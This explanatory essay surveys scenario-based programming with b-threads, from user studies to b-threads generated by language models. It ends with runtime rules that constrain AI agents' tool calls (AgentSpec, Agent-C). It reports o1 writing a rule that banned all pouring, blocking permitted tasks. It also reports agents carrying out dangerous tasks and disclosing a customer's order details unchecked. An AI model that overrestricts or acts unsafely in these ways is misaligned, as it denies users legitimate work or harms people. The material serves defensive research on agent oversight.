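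A later interface accepts controlled English, a subset of English with a fixed grammar. Gordon and Harel, in *Evaluating Live Sequence Charts as a Programming Technique for Non-programmers*, give an example that begins "when the user clicks the c-button, the light state changes to on". The tool parses the sentence and asks the user to settle any ambiguity. It also checks names against existing objects, so a writer who calls the light a "lamp" learns that this would create a new object. The tool infers the trigger, the conditions and which steps are mandatory from the wording.

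Gordon and Harel also combined sentences with demonstrations in an interface called Show&Tell. A user can type "when the user" and then click a button on the mock-up, and the tool suggests continuing with "clicks the button". The user therefore doesn't have to remember what each object is called.

*A Decentralized Approach for Programming Interactive Applications with JavaScript and Blockly* (Marron, Weiss and Wiener, 2012) describes a tool in which users build b-threads by snapping coloured blocks together on a canvas. One block holds a whole b-thread. Another is a synchronisation point with slots for the events to request, wait for and block, and a third reports which event occurred. The tool translates the result into JavaScript.

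The position of a b-thread on the canvas also sets its priority, with higher ones taking precedence. Users therefore don't have to assign priority numbers, but rearranging the canvas to tidy it may change what the program does. Events in this version are plain strings, so a misspelled name in a blocking slot could leave the intended event unblocked without warning.

All these tools still require someone to choose the events. Marron and colleagues recommend starting with the sensors and actuators, and they expect interface designers and programmers to negotiate over the events. The nurse's rule needs events for the start and end of an examination. If the robot cannot detect them, switching to a different interface will not help.

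### Writing one scenario

When people describe behaviour in their own words, they often produce something close to a scenario. In a study described in *A Programming System for Children that is Designed for Usability*, participants watched scenes from the game PacMan, such as PacMan meeting a monster or eating a power pill, and wrote down on blank paper how the game should work. The children tended to write rules that began with "if" or "when". Because participants could write any sentence they liked, the study shows how people start to describe a rule, but not whether they can make it exact.

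Beginners also tend to divide programs into scenario-like pieces. Michal Gordon, Assaf Marron and Orni Meerbaum-Salant (2012), in *Spaghetti for the Main Course?*, discuss novices who did this without guidance in Scratch, a block language for children. They take it as evidence that building from separate scenarios is mentally easier than designing from the top down. Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Scenario-Based Programming*, find this interesting but think the argument needs further study. Even if the habit comes naturally, it can produce programs that are hard to follow, which programmers call "spaghetti". Scratch also has no way for one script to veto another's action, so its users get no practice with blocking.

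The best evidence about ordinary users comes from home automation. Services such as IFTTT let people write rules of the form "if this happens, then do that", such as turning on the porch light when someone arrives. Written as a b-thread, such a rule would wait for one event and request another. In a test with 226 people, Blase Ur and colleagues (2014) found that inexperienced users quickly learned to write rules with several triggers or actions (*Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home*). They also analysed 67,169 rules shared on IFTTT and found great variety, so users were evidently not just copying a few popular ones.

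The main comparison of interfaces for live sequence charts is Gordon and Harel's pilot study of 12 programmers. All of them already knew the charts, most from a graduate course, and ten had experience with Java. They first used each interface to create a chart that displays "Hello World" when the user clicks a start button.

| Interface | Average time |
|---|---|
| Drawing the diagram | 7.6 minutes |
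| Play-in | 5.3 minutes |
| Controlled English | 5.25 minutes |
| Show&Tell | 4.0 minutes |

Drawing was significantly slower than controlled English or Show&Tell, while the other three interfaces did not differ significantly. The times include learning each tool, which helps explain why people who knew the language needed five minutes to enter one short sentence.

The participants then added rules to a simple game for teaching letters and colours, using whichever interface they liked. Nine of the 12 chose controlled English. Seven also programmed similar rules in Java, which took 29.6 minutes on average, compared with 25.7 minutes with charts. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). Ten of the 12 said that charts were easier than Java for the task, although only seven had completed the Java part.

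Gordon and Harel consider the similar times encouraging, because the participants had more experience with Java than with charts. But the participants never ran their programs. They recorded a task as finished when they felt it was, so the study measured how quickly people wrote rules but not how often the rules were right.

The two people who did not prefer controlled English were unsure how to phrase their sentences and found the tool's suggestions for fixing errors inadequate. Others were confused at first but soon learned which patterns the tool accepted. Phrasing may be harder for someone who has never used a formal language, because the grammar excludes some good English sentences and a beginner has no way to guess which ones.

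Gordon and Harel proposed a proper test with non-programmers, but the only experiment in their proposal used ten programmers with two to ten years of Java experience. It lasted more than three hours, and participants needed personal help while learning the English interface. Gordon and Harel expected people with no knowledge of the charts to need even more time.

The high-school students are closer to beginners, though they had already taken programming courses. They took a 45-hour course on live sequence charts and spent the second half working in teams on projects such as a coffee machine and a memory game. Four of the five teams submitted a project, and all four programs carried out their main function. The team that modelled an elevator used forbidden scenarios for its safety requirements, although the teacher had mentioned the feature only briefly. The students thought of this use themselves,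 which is encouraging for override rules.

Prior programming experience did not always help. Live sequence charts let a writer apply a rule to every object that meets a condition, such as pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Six of the nine graduate students had substantial experience in object-oriented programming, and three of those six never used such a condition in a meaningful way. The three students with less experience all used it properly. Alexandron and colleagues suggest that the experienced students treated the feature as a familiar one from Java or C++ and missed what was new about it. The groups are tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that non-programmers will do worse at everything.

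### Reading someone else's scenario

People can write a correct scenario without knowing everything it permits. For one exam question in Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2016), *Teaching Nondeterminism Through Programming*, high-school students had to write a chart that turns off an oven's light and heating element when the user turns off its main switch. The requirement sets no order for these two steps, so a correct chart has to leave the order open. All ten students who chose the question did this, but one of them had failed a separate task, which was to decide whether a given chart could run in more than one order. The researchers left that student out of the score, because a student can leave the order open without realising it.

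The separate task tested reading. In one version, a calculator copies the value of a pressed key to two places, in either order, and then shows a result. Students had to decide whether the chart could run in several orders and, if so, give two of them. The 26 answers averaged 83 percent, with half marks for partly correct ones. This is a good result for a new language, but missing an ordering is the kind of error that can leave a conflict unnoticed.

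Evidence from interviews is more favourable. In Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2014), *Scenario-Based Programming*, a high-school student said she understood most of a teammate's charts and had needed to ask about them perhaps once. Earlier in the interview, she correctly explained one of those charts by matching its parts to steps in making coffee. The chart kept the whole sequence together, so she did not have to reconstruct it from separate descriptions of the cup sensor and the display. However, she had helped plan the machine and could ask the chart's author, advantages that a nurse would lack when reading a rule two years after its author left.

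Elyasaf and colleagues claim that the b-threads in their railway-crossing model are readable and comprehensible to all stakeholders. In one sense this is plausible, because each b-thread has a requirement as its name. This is one of them, translated from JavaScript to Python:

```python
@thread
def no_train_enters_while_barriers_are_up():
    while True:
        yield sync(waitFor=LOWER, block=ENTERING)
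        yield sync(waitFor=RAISE)
```

A station manager could read the rule's name and agree with it, but the code is harder to understand. The last line may look unnecessary because it neither requests nor forbids anything, but it keeps the rule from blocking trains again before the barriers go up. Without it, the b-thread would return to its first synchronisation point as soon as the barriers came down and keep blocking the waiting train. The crossing would then halt, because another rule keeps the barriers down until that train has left.

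To find this mistake, a reader has to know that a block lasts only as long as its synchronisation point, and that a loop brings it back. A good name may make the mistake harder to notice, because it still describes the intended rule after somebody has broken the code. A reader who checks only the names is checking a list of requirements, without checking whether the code meets them.

### Predicting what a set will do

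The same exam included a question about two charts for a mobile phone. The first sends a number stored in the phone's memory, which triggers the second, and some of the second chart's steps can occur in any order. Students had to list the events, decide whether several orders were possible and give two. They scored 76 percent on average over 18 answers, against 83 percent for single charts. The gap is small, and the questions differed in other ways, so it doesn't show how quickly prediction gets harder as charts are added. But students lost about a quarter of the marks with only two charts, and an agent could easily have dozens.

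The teams' projects varied more. A student from the coffee-machine team promptly listed the different orders in which its charts could run. The memory-game team had a clear expectation that their program would produce a new random sequence each time, so they were able to notice that it kept repeating one and trace this to a fault in the development tool.

The elevator team had used forbidden scenarios readily but struggled with a fairly ordinary situation, simultaneous calls from different floors. It avoided the problem by assuming that a new call arrives only after the elevator has dealt with the previous one. When an interviewer asked a team member what the program would do if two calls arrived together, the student could not describe its behaviour in enough detail.

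Experienced programmers also made wrong predictions. In five of the graduates' seven projects, Alexandron and colleagues found charts used like functions, where one piece of code calls another and waits for it to finish. One student's main chart changed an engine's speed and then wrote to a log, and each step triggered its own chart. The student meant the logging to start after the speed change had finished. But charts run side by side, so the logging chart could start while the speed chart was still running.

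This student and three others prevented such problems by making the main chart wait for a special event that signals completion. Alexandron and colleagues consider this a poor use of the language because it turns concurrent scenarios back into a sequential program. It is still a sensible repair if the order matters. Its main drawback is that if someone later deletes the smaller chart, the main one will wait for an event that never happens.

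Non-programmers will bring their own assumptions to charts, even if they do not expect charts to behave like functions. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Justin Huang and Maya Cakmak, 2015) found that people interpret the same home-automation rule in different ways. The paper distinguishes events, such as someone arriving, from states, such as it being dark, and actions that finish by themselves, such as sending a message, from those that last until something ends them. Given the rule "if it is dark, turn on the light", one person may expect the light to go off at dawn, while another may expect it to stay on.

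B-threads settle part of this ambiguity because every synchronisation point has a definite end, but the writer has to specify that end. The rule "do not vacuum while someone is asleep" must start blocking when the person falls asleep and stop when the person wakes. If the writer leaves out the second condition, the robot will never vacuum that room again.

Home-automation rules are also harder to predict when they contain mistakes. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) identified ten classes of bugs, including rules that turn something on with no rule to turn it off. In its study, 153 online participants saw a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, the bug made it harder for participants to predict correctly what would happen, even though a correct prediction is most useful when a rule has a bug.

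Scenarios are probably harder to work with than these results suggest. A home-automation rule can only add an action, whereas a scenario can also block one that another scenario requests. To predict the outcome, a reader has to know what each scenario requests and which blocks are in force at that moment.

### Running the program to find out

The students usually ran the program to see how a new scenario interacted with the others, rather than trying to work it out in advance. Alexandron and colleagues compare this to using a calculator instead of doing the arithmetic yourself, and argue that it frees people to think about what the system should do. They also report that some students could not fully simulate their own systems in their heads, and acknowledge that this may make debugging harder.

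The comparison with a calculator is too generous. A calculator gives the answer to a sum, while one run of a scenario program shows one of the sequences that the rules permit. If a proportion p of runs ends badly and each run is independent, the chance of seeing no bad run in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The bath program with three measures of hot water, ten of cold and a rule against pouring hot twice in a row fails in 11 of 1,024 runs when the arbiter chooses at random. The chance of seeing no failure in 20 trial runs is (1013/1024)²⁰, or about 81 percent. In 100 runs, it is still about 34 percent. With a fixed ranking of the b-threads, repeating the trial would always give the same result.

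Watching a run also helps only if the viewer can recognise a mistake. One graduate student, whose project simulated a pet cat, said that if the sleeping cat failed to run away when a delivery arrived, one could always say it hadn't heard. Hardly any behaviour counts as a bug under such a loose standard. A nurse would know much better what a medicine robot should do, and so may judge its runs better than the engineer who wrote the code.

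Visual displays can help people understand a run afterwards. Harel and colleagues describe TraceVis, a tool that shows a run as a table with a column for each b-thread and a row for each synchronisation point. A green star marks the selected event, and red squares mark requests that some b-thread blocked, so a maintainer can see which rule stopped an action. The table is less helpful for finding events that no b-thread requested, because there is nothing to mark.

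People can also leave gaps without noticing that there is a decision to make. In the game from Gordon and Harel's experiment, a player had to click both a letter and a colour, and the instructions didn't mention the order. The participants who used controlled English did not think about the order, and their charts accepted only one. A child who clicked the colour first might get no credit for a correct answer. The question was easier to notice in Java, and three people discussed it, but all but one of the Java programs also depended on the order.

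### Changing the set without breaking it

Defenders of behavioral programming argue that giving each requirement its own scenario, or b-thread, makes maintenance easier because a person who wants to change a requirement knows where to look. To add or remove a requirement, that person adds or removes a b-thread. Elyasaf and colleagues call such an addition "purely additive". Harel and colleagues say that developers can add or remove tactics in a tic-tac-toe program to produce versions that play at different levels.

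The graduate students' experience supports part of this argument. They built systems with live sequence charts and with statecharts, which describe each object separately. When they used statecharts, they planned how a new feature would fit into the existing objects before writing it, whereas with live sequence charts they wrote the feature first. One student recalled four or five design meetings for the statechart project, but said that with live sequence charts "it just flowed".

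As the student also mentioned, that comparison is weakened by the statechart project having come first. By the second project, the students had more practice at designing systems, and some were modelling the same system again. They could also choose different parts of the system for the two projects, so the tasks may not have been equal. The interviews took place afterwards and relied on what the students remembered.

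The same result can also be read less favourably. Writing a feature before thinking about how it fits with the others lets a person concentrate on one thing at a time, which is why Alexandron and colleagues welcome it, but it is also how individually sensible scenarios come into conflict. The design meetings may have been tedious, but they made the students discuss interactions that they could postpone when using the charts.

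Some changes are not local even in the code. Suppose the hospital's robot begins to clean rooms as well as deliver medicine, and an engineer replaces the event "enter room" with "enter to deliver" and "enter to clean". A rule that still blocks "enter room" will look correct but no longer stop anything. Marron and colleagues expect changes to events to be manageable because small b-threads are easy to edit, but the maintainer still has to find every b-thread that names the old event and decide whether its rule should apply to deliveries, cleaning or both.

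Different kinds of change call for different knowledge about the rest of the set.

| Change | What the maintainer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Add a prohibition | Whether the agent can still complete its duties |
| Add a request | Whether another scenario already requests the same event |
| Remove a scenario | Whether any other scenario waits for events that only this one requests |
| Split or rename an event | Which scenarios mention it, and what each was meant to cover |

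Few studies have tested whether people can make such changes. The high-school exams included questions that asked students to modify systems, and the class averaged 89, 92 and 90 percent on its three exams. But these averages combine modifying with writing and reading, so they do not show how well the students did on changes alone. The exams were also on paper, and students complained that correcting even a small error in a drawn chart meant erasing it and starting again. That problem is due more to paper than to scenarios.

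The closest evidence on repeated changes comes from a related method. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Dor Ma'ayan and Shahar Maoz (2023) followed a university class for a semester as students wrote specifications in temporal logic and used a tool to generate programs from them. They collected more than 500 versions of over 80 specifications, roughly six versions of each, and more than 2,500 messages between participants. The method clearly helped with some tasks, but the students ran into specifications that no program could satisfy, long waits for the tool, and gaps between what they knew about the system and what they had written in the specifications.

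Another difficulty was that a generated program can sometimes satisfy its specification by forcing the environment to break an assumption. For example, if a specification requires good behaviour only while people stay out of a robot's way, the robot might meet it by trapping someone in its path. University students had these problems even with a dedicated tool and other people to ask. Hospital ward staff would probably find them harder, although the students were attempting something more ambitious than a few override rules.

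No published study seems to have followed a set of scenarios for months or years while people without programming training maintained it. The experiments with live sequence charts also do not test whether a newcomer can change a rule correctly after its author has gone. The claim that scenarios make maintenance easier therefore rests on an argument about their structure, worked examples by the method's inventors and the memories of a few students. The argument about structure holds for finding and editing a rule, but none of this evidence shows that non-programmers can judge the consequences of an edit.

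For now, the nurse could reasonably write and approve rules while a tool checks the combined set after every change. When the tool finds a dead end, it could replay that run on the mock-up, so the nurse sees the robot stuck outside a room with medicine that is due. The nurse could then decide which rule should give way. This way, non-programmers would judge concrete events, as they already do at work, instead of predicting how a dozen rules will interact. The ward would still need someone who can program and understands the protocol to make the change.

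## Can language models write scenarios that compose?

A language model could write the code for a hospital ward that has no programmer. The nurse would state each rule in ordinary words, the model would turn it into a b-thread, the engine would combine the b-threads, and a model checker would check the combination. Because each b-thread covers one rule, the model would never have to design the whole program, and a person could inspect each short b-thread separately.

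### Teaching a chatbot the protocol

Harel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *On Augmenting Scenario-Based Modeling with Generative AI*, used ChatGPT to write scenarios. They first gave it a short explanation of how scenarios request, wait for and block events, and an example of the format they wanted. The first system was a version of the bath program that starts to pour when the water level is low. They described the hot tap scenario almost state by state. For the rule that hot and cold must alternate, they gave only the aim and told ChatGPT that the scenario should use blocking and request nothing. ChatGPT produced a correct scenario in both cases.

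In their proposed workflow, the model also writes test cases and properties for a model checker. Engineers then check everything with tools outside the chatbot. If they find an error, they correct the prompt instead of the code and have the model rewrite the scenario, so that the written requirement and the code still match.

The outside tools are necessary because the model can be wrong about what a program does. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to simulate a set of scenarios, it at first described the run the designers wanted instead of the one the rules would produce. It did better on a question about flashing lights. Two scenarios request a red and a green flash after every clock tick, a third blocks red on every third tick, and a fourth blocks green on every fifth. ChatGPT correctly answered that neither light can flash on every fifteenth tick.

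*Enhancing Scenario-Based Modeling Using Large Language Models* (Harel, Katz and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of this work, includes a similar question that ChatGPT answered correctly only after several corrections. The question was whether two events ever coincide if one happens every 3 seconds, starting at 0, and the other happens at second 77 and every 75 seconds after that. They never do, because 77 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and adding 75 doesn't change the remainder. A model can therefore help by suggesting conflicts, which a person or tool can then confirm, but its answer that there are none is much less useful.

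Harel and colleagues also list bugs in the scenarios that ChatGPT wrote for a robot crossing a grid. One scenario had to block several moves at once, but ChatGPT gave each blocked move its own synchronisation point. A block lasts only as long as the point that declares it, so most of the forbidden moves would have been allowed at any given time. Another scenario checked the surroundings of the cell the robot had just left. Testing caught these mistakes. A small change to a prompt could also alter correct code, so the researchers recommend comparing every new version with the previous one and repeating the tests.

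Tests written by the same model need checking too. ChatGPT wrote a program to flash a light for half a second every 3 seconds, and a test that checked for half a second on and 2.5 seconds off. If the real periods are 0.501 and 2.501 seconds, the program may pass, although each cycle is 0.002 seconds too long. After 750 flashes, or about 37 minutes, the light would be 1.5 seconds late, halfway between two required flashes.

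### One b-thread for each requirement

Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss (2024), in *Boosting LLM-Based Software Generation by Aligning Code with Requirements*, compared generated b-threads with generated Python of the ordinary kind. They gave GPT-4 four requirements for a railway crossing:

1. Each train approaches, enters and leaves, in that order.
2. The barriers go down when a train approaches, and later go up.
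3. No train enters while the barriers are up.
4. The barriers do not go up while a train is passing.

When they asked for a Python function, GPT-4 wrote a fixed sequence of events with random events before and after it, which violated all four requirements. When they asked for b-threads, it wrote one for each requirement. The researchers found a mistake only in the third:

```python
@thread
def req_3():
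    while True:
        yield sync(waitFor=APPROACHING)
        yield sync(waitFor=LEAVING, block=ENTERING)
```

This b-thread should hold the train until the barriers are down. Instead it holds the train until the train has left, but a train must enter before it can leave. If another b-thread supplies the trains, the first train approaches, the barriers go down, and the crossing halts. Checking requirement 3 alone would not reveal the error, because no train ever enters while the barriers are up.

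Yaacov and colleagues suggest waiting for LOWER instead of LEAVING. This lets the first train through, but the crossing can still halt if a second train arrives before the barriers go up.

| Event | Blocked afterwards |
|---|---|
| First train approaches | Entering, raising |
| Barriers go down | Raising |
| First train enters | Raising |
| First train leaves | Nothing |
| Second train approaches | Entering, raising |

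The barriers are still down at the end of this sequence, so the second train should be free to enter. But the repaired b-thread is waiting for them to go down again, which they can't do without first going up, and the b-thread for requirement 4 prevents that until the train has left. The rule that Elyasaf and colleagues wrote by hand for their own model of the crossing avoids this because it starts blocking trains again only when the barriers go up. The language model's mistake was easy to see in four lines of code, but the flaw in the human repair appears only in combination with another rule, so it makes sense to check for dead ends after every repair, whether a person or a language model made it.

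The researchers then had GPT-3.5 implement 20 specifications, with 149 requirements in total, in both styles. They sampled 100 runs of each program and tested them against each requirement. The b-threads did better on 52 requirements, ordinary Python did better on 37, and the two tied on the other 60.

Yaacov and colleagues call this advantage statistically significant, citing a figure of 95.5 percent. But that is the probability that b-threads would do better in 52 or fewer of the 89 decided cases if each were a coin toss. The usual test uses the probability of 52 or more, which is about 7 percent. If we count whole specifications, b-threads did better on 12, Python did better on five, and three were tied. This is weak evidence in favour of b-threads, and it comes from a model far behind current ones.

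A generated b-thread can also fail because it names the wrong event. Bar-Sinai and Weiss, in *Breaking the Model-Based Testing Barrier*, had ChatGPT write b-threads for testing an online shop. It needed two or three attempts per scenario, and sometimes used event names that did not exist or left out synchronisation. An invented name wastes some time in a test, but a prohibition that uses one blocks nothing. The combined b-threads produced about 150 tests, 31 of which revealed behaviour that standard test scripts had missed. Bar-Sinai co-founded the company that makes the testing tool, so the assessment is not neutral.

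A formal list of the permitted names would let a tool reject such a rule. Web services often publish one already, as a contract that lists their operations. Weiss and colleagues generated b-threads automatically from the contracts of four services. Their richer set of b-threads confirmed all 11 classes of fault in the study, while a simpler set from the same contracts confirmed none. Someone would have to write such a contract for a ward's robot.

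### Connect4 and a rule that had to yield

Ayelet Berzack and Guy Katz, in *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, describe using GPT-4 and later Claude to build a program that plays Connect4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. Berzack and Katz listed the rules of the game, gave the model background on b-threads, and asked for one b-thread at a time. When they asked for several at once, the code was often bloated or inconsistent.

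The model sometimes invented functions, and it did not always follow the division of work between b-threads. The b-thread for the human player was supposed to request every cell in the chosen column, and another b-thread was supposed to block the illegal ones. In the model's first version, the player's b-thread worked out the lowest free cell itself. The model corrected this after the researchers explained which b-thread had that job.

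They then added strategies, using a model checker to search for games that the program could lose. For each game, they asked the language model what had gone wrong and had it write a b-thread to prevent it. In one game, the opponent had three discs on a diagonal with both ends open, so the program could block only one end. The language model could not identify the problem, but it wrote a suitable b-thread once the researchers described the pattern. They also kept lost games as tests. In each test, a b-thread blocks all moves except those that led to the loss, which shows whether the program can still lose that way.

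The finished program won all ten games against one online opponent. It also beat two others, and those games weren't repeated because these opponents always play the same way. The program moved first every time, and the first player can always win Connect4 with perfect play. The whole game was too large for the model checker, so the researchers fixed six sequences of opening moves. They proved that the program wins from each of them whatever the opponent does next, but it can still lose games that open differently.

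The most instructive problem was a conflict between strategies. Some b-threads blocked a move because it would later let the opponent threaten two lines at once, even when that move would have completed four in a row and won the game. No request can override a block under the ordinary protocol, so the program could not play the winning move.

The model suggested giving priorities to blocks as well as requests. In the version that Berzack and Katz adopted, a blocked event e can still happen if

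r(e) > b(e)

where r(e) is the highest priority with which any b-thread requests e, and b(e) is the highest priority with which any b-thread blocks it. The arbiter picks the event with the highest request priority among those that remain. A block of this kind is soft. A hard block has infinite priority, so no request can override it.

This works well in Connect4, where a winning move makes every later danger irrelevant. But it removes a useful guarantee, because a new b-thread with a large enough number can now override any soft block. Rules that protect people should therefore be hard. Two hard blocks can still leave an agent with no permitted action, as when DeepRM, the neural-network scheduler, may neither start a job nor pass. Making one of the blocks soft would let the scheduler act, but someone has to decide which one.

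### Generated strategies for Taki

*From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code*, by Adiel Ashrov, Tom Yaacov and Guy Katz, tests whether generated b-threads fit into an existing program. In the card game Taki, players try to get rid of their cards, normally by matching the colour, number or type of the last card played. A TAKI card lets a player discard several cards of one colour in one turn, until they close the sequence. A Super TAKI does the same and can follow a card of any colour.

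In the existing program, one b-thread per player requests every card in that player's hand, and other b-threads block illegal moves. A strategy can request some of those cards again with a higher priority, or temporarily block a legal card, without repeating the rules of the game.

GPT-5.4, using the coding tool Codex, wrote one strategy in each of four configurations. Every prompt included the official rulebook. The model could run tests and correct its own code, but received no human feedback.

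| Configuration | Other material in the prompt | Output | Wins against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| PY-BASE | Interface for Python players | Python | 59.4% |
| PY-SBP-CORE | The same, plus the game's b-threads | Python | 59.8% |
| PY-SBP-STRATEGIES | The same, plus hand-written strategy b-threads | Python | 62.5% |
| SBP-NATIVE | The game's b-threads, a guide to the library and the same strategies | B-threads | 64.9% |

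Each percentage comes from 10,000 games against an opponent that plays a random legal card, with each side starting about half of them. No game ended in a runtime error, a dead end or a draw. Adding the game's b-threads to the rulebook made little difference, since the gap between the first two configurations could easily be chance (p = 0.42). The results clearly improved only with the examples of strategy.

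The generated b-threads also played directly against the three generated Python players and won 52.3, 51.9 and 51.2 percent of the games, in the order of the table. Against three strategies that the researchers wrote by hand, they won between 52.3 and 52.5 percent. These margins are small, but they show that a model can write b-threads that play at least as well as the Python players it writes.

Ten thousand games measure a program's strength to within about one percentage point. But each configuration produced only one program, and a second attempt with the same prompt might have produced a much better or worse player. The table therefore ranks four programs but can't establish that one way of prompting is better than another.

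Ashrov, Yaacov and Katz then added a hand-written b-thread to the generated ones, which blocks Super TAKI while an ordinary TAKI sequence is open. They had the generated strategy play against itself with the extra rule applied to neither player, to one, to the other, and to both. All 40,000 games finished without errors, dead ends or draws, including the 30,000 with the extra rule. If the games are independent, the failure rate with the extra rule is below about 1 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence.

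However, this was an easy combination. The extra b-thread comes from one of the example strategies in the model's prompt, and a player forbidden to use a Super TAKI can still close the sequence. A harder test would add prohibitions that the model had never seen, including some that together block every available action.

The study covers one game, in which nothing external interrupts a player mid-sequence the way a patient might interrupt a robot. The researchers also did not test whether people can understand or review the generated b-threads, which they leave to future work.

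### What the nurse still has to settle

Writing the code is no longer the main obstacle. GPT-4 confused a train's departure with the lowering of the barriers, while GPT-5.4 extended a working program without human correction. But the nurse still has to check whether a generated b-thread matches the intended rule. "Keep the robot out during an examination" doesn't cover a robot that is already in the room when the examination begins. A model given only this sentence has to choose how to handle that case, and the nurse may never learn that it made a choice. In the grid experiment, ChatGPT numbered the cells differently from how the user had pictured them, and the user wrote down a numbering requirement only after that.

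More detailed instructions should help. In *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models*, Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei (2026) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini write test scenarios in structured plain language. The models wrote good scenarios from detailed requirement descriptions alone, but poor ones from user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants. These scenarios were not b-threads, but a nurse's one-sentence rule is closer to a user story than to a detailed description.

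The nurse could ask the model to explain the finished b-thread in English, but the explanation might describe the intended behavior and omit the mistake, as ChatGPT's first simulations did. Letting the nurse judge a few concrete runs would be safer, and a model can help choose them. When Harel and colleagues asked how a program could satisfy the light-flashing requirement literally and still behave badly, ChatGPT suggested one that flashed a red light between the green flashes.

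Some cases will show that the rule needs an exception. In an example from Harel and colleagues, a driver taking a critically ill patient to hospital may cautiously pass a red light on a deserted street. On the ward, a patient might collapse during an examination while the robot is outside with the medicine. A model could write a b-thread that lets the robot in or one that keeps it out, and a checker could confirm that either version works. The ward staff should decide which version the robot runs, preferably before such a case arises.

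## Do composable rules work for language-model agents?

A language model can also be the agent that the rules restrain. On the same ward, an assistant built on such a model might read the staff's messages, order medicine and write to patients' relatives. It acts by writing text for a person to read or by calling a tool, a function that another program runs. A tool call has a name and arguments, as in `order_medicine(drug="heparin", units=20)`.

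Tool calls work naturally as events because they are named and observable, and the program that runs the agent receives each call before carrying it out, so it can refuse. A rule against ordering the same drug twice in a day for one patient needs only the tool's name, its arguments and a record of earlier calls. The model can fill in the arguments in countless ways, but a b-thread can block every call that meets a condition, without listing the calls individually.

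### Events that depend on meaning

Suppose the agent must not reveal a diagnosis to relatives before the doctor has spoken to them. The engine can detect exactly when a message is sent, but it has no exact test for whether the message reveals a diagnosis, since "She is moving to the cancer ward" reveals one without naming it. As with "be considerate", someone has to supply a classifier, and the engine will enforce the rule using the classifier's labels even when they are wrong.

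Even with a good classifier, such a rule can be impractical because most of the messages it blocks may be harmless. Suppose the classifier catches 99 percent of forbidden messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and one message in 1,000 is forbidden. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 99 of the 100 forbidden ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91 percent of the messages the rule blocks are harmless.

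Classification errors last longer when a b-thread waits for the event instead of blocking it. For example, a b-thread might wait for a relative to ask for no more messages, then block all further messages to that person. If the classifier misses the request, the b-thread stays at its first synchronisation point, and every message goes out for the rest of the conversation.

Tool calls can hide the same problem. If a coding agent's only tool runs Python, a rule can detect exactly when the agent uses it, but whether the program deletes a sensitive file depends on the code. Designers can sometimes avoid needing a classifier by changing the interface. For example, if customers click a button to consent, a shop's agent doesn't have to decide whether "I suppose so" means yes.

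### AgentSpec: trigger, check and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a rule language for agents of this kind. Their introductory example concerns an assistant that can transfer money:

```
rule @confirm_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, here a transfer the agent is about to make. The check is a condition, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient is not a family member, the enforcement pauses the agent and asks the user whether to proceed. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a specified action, or make the model reconsider its plan.

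This is close to the triple that Katz used for override rules, except that the check is a Python function that receives the user's request and the history. The function can take earlier steps into account, but it has to search the history each time, whereas a b-thread keeps its current position in the scenario.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run Python in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, totaling 58 programs, the agent's code did not contain the flaw being tested. The rules caught 91 percent of the rest. Most of the programs they missed can leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long they take to run.

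The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. Every instruction in this test asked for something risky. In ordinary work, where most programs are harmless, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags.

The rules worked better for a simulated household robot, whose events are physical actions such as "pick" and "pour". Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks in a category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule, which allows pouring only onto listed objects such as houseplants, prevented 96 dangerous tasks. This is good evidence that rules work when events are concrete, although the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards they tested.

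OpenAI's o1, an older model, also wrote rules from examples. Its rules caught 87 percent of risky programs in cases it had not seen. Some failures came from checks that recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 71 percent, which would mean that nearly everything the rules stopped was dangerous but that 29 percent of dangerous cases got through. Elsewhere it gives 96 percent as the share of dangerous cases stopped, so these figures are hard to interpret. Given a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely, o1 banned pouring altogether, which would prevent the robot from watering houseplants.

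### Agent-C: rules about order

Many rules for tool calls concern their order, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a language called Agent-C for them. Its main forms are these:

| Form | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|
| Before | Before the agent reads a file, it must have opened that file |
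| After | After the agent opens a file, it must close that file |
| Seq | The agent uses a certain resource and later disposes of it |
| Forall | Every deletion avoids a certain folder |
| Exists | The agent creates a certain resource at least once |

Agent-C keeps a trace τ, which lists each call with its arguments, its output and relevant facts from the tools' records. When the model proposes a call c, Agent-C combines the rules Ψ with the extended trace and asks a solver whether any values can make the resulting formula true. It allows the call only if

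Ψ ∧ ⟦τ :: c⟧ is satisfiable

where τ :: c is the trace with c added at the end, and the double brackets stand for its translation into logic. If the call fails this test, the model has to generate another. With an open-weight model, which developers can run themselves, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the output. With a model behind a company's interface, it has to prompt the model again from the start.

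In one test case, a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a camera. An agent that relied on DynaGuard, a second language model that judges the first one's output, opened her order and disclosed its details without checking who she was. Agent-C requires an earlier, successful search for the customer, and the customer it found must own the order. A b-thread could express much the same rule:

```python
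@thread
def identify_before_lookup():
    customer = yield sync(waitFor=customer_found,
                          block=any_order_lookup)
    yield sync(block=lookups_of_orders_not_owned_by(customer))
```

The second synchronisation point waits for nothing, so its block lasts until the conversation ends. This version assumes one customer per conversation.

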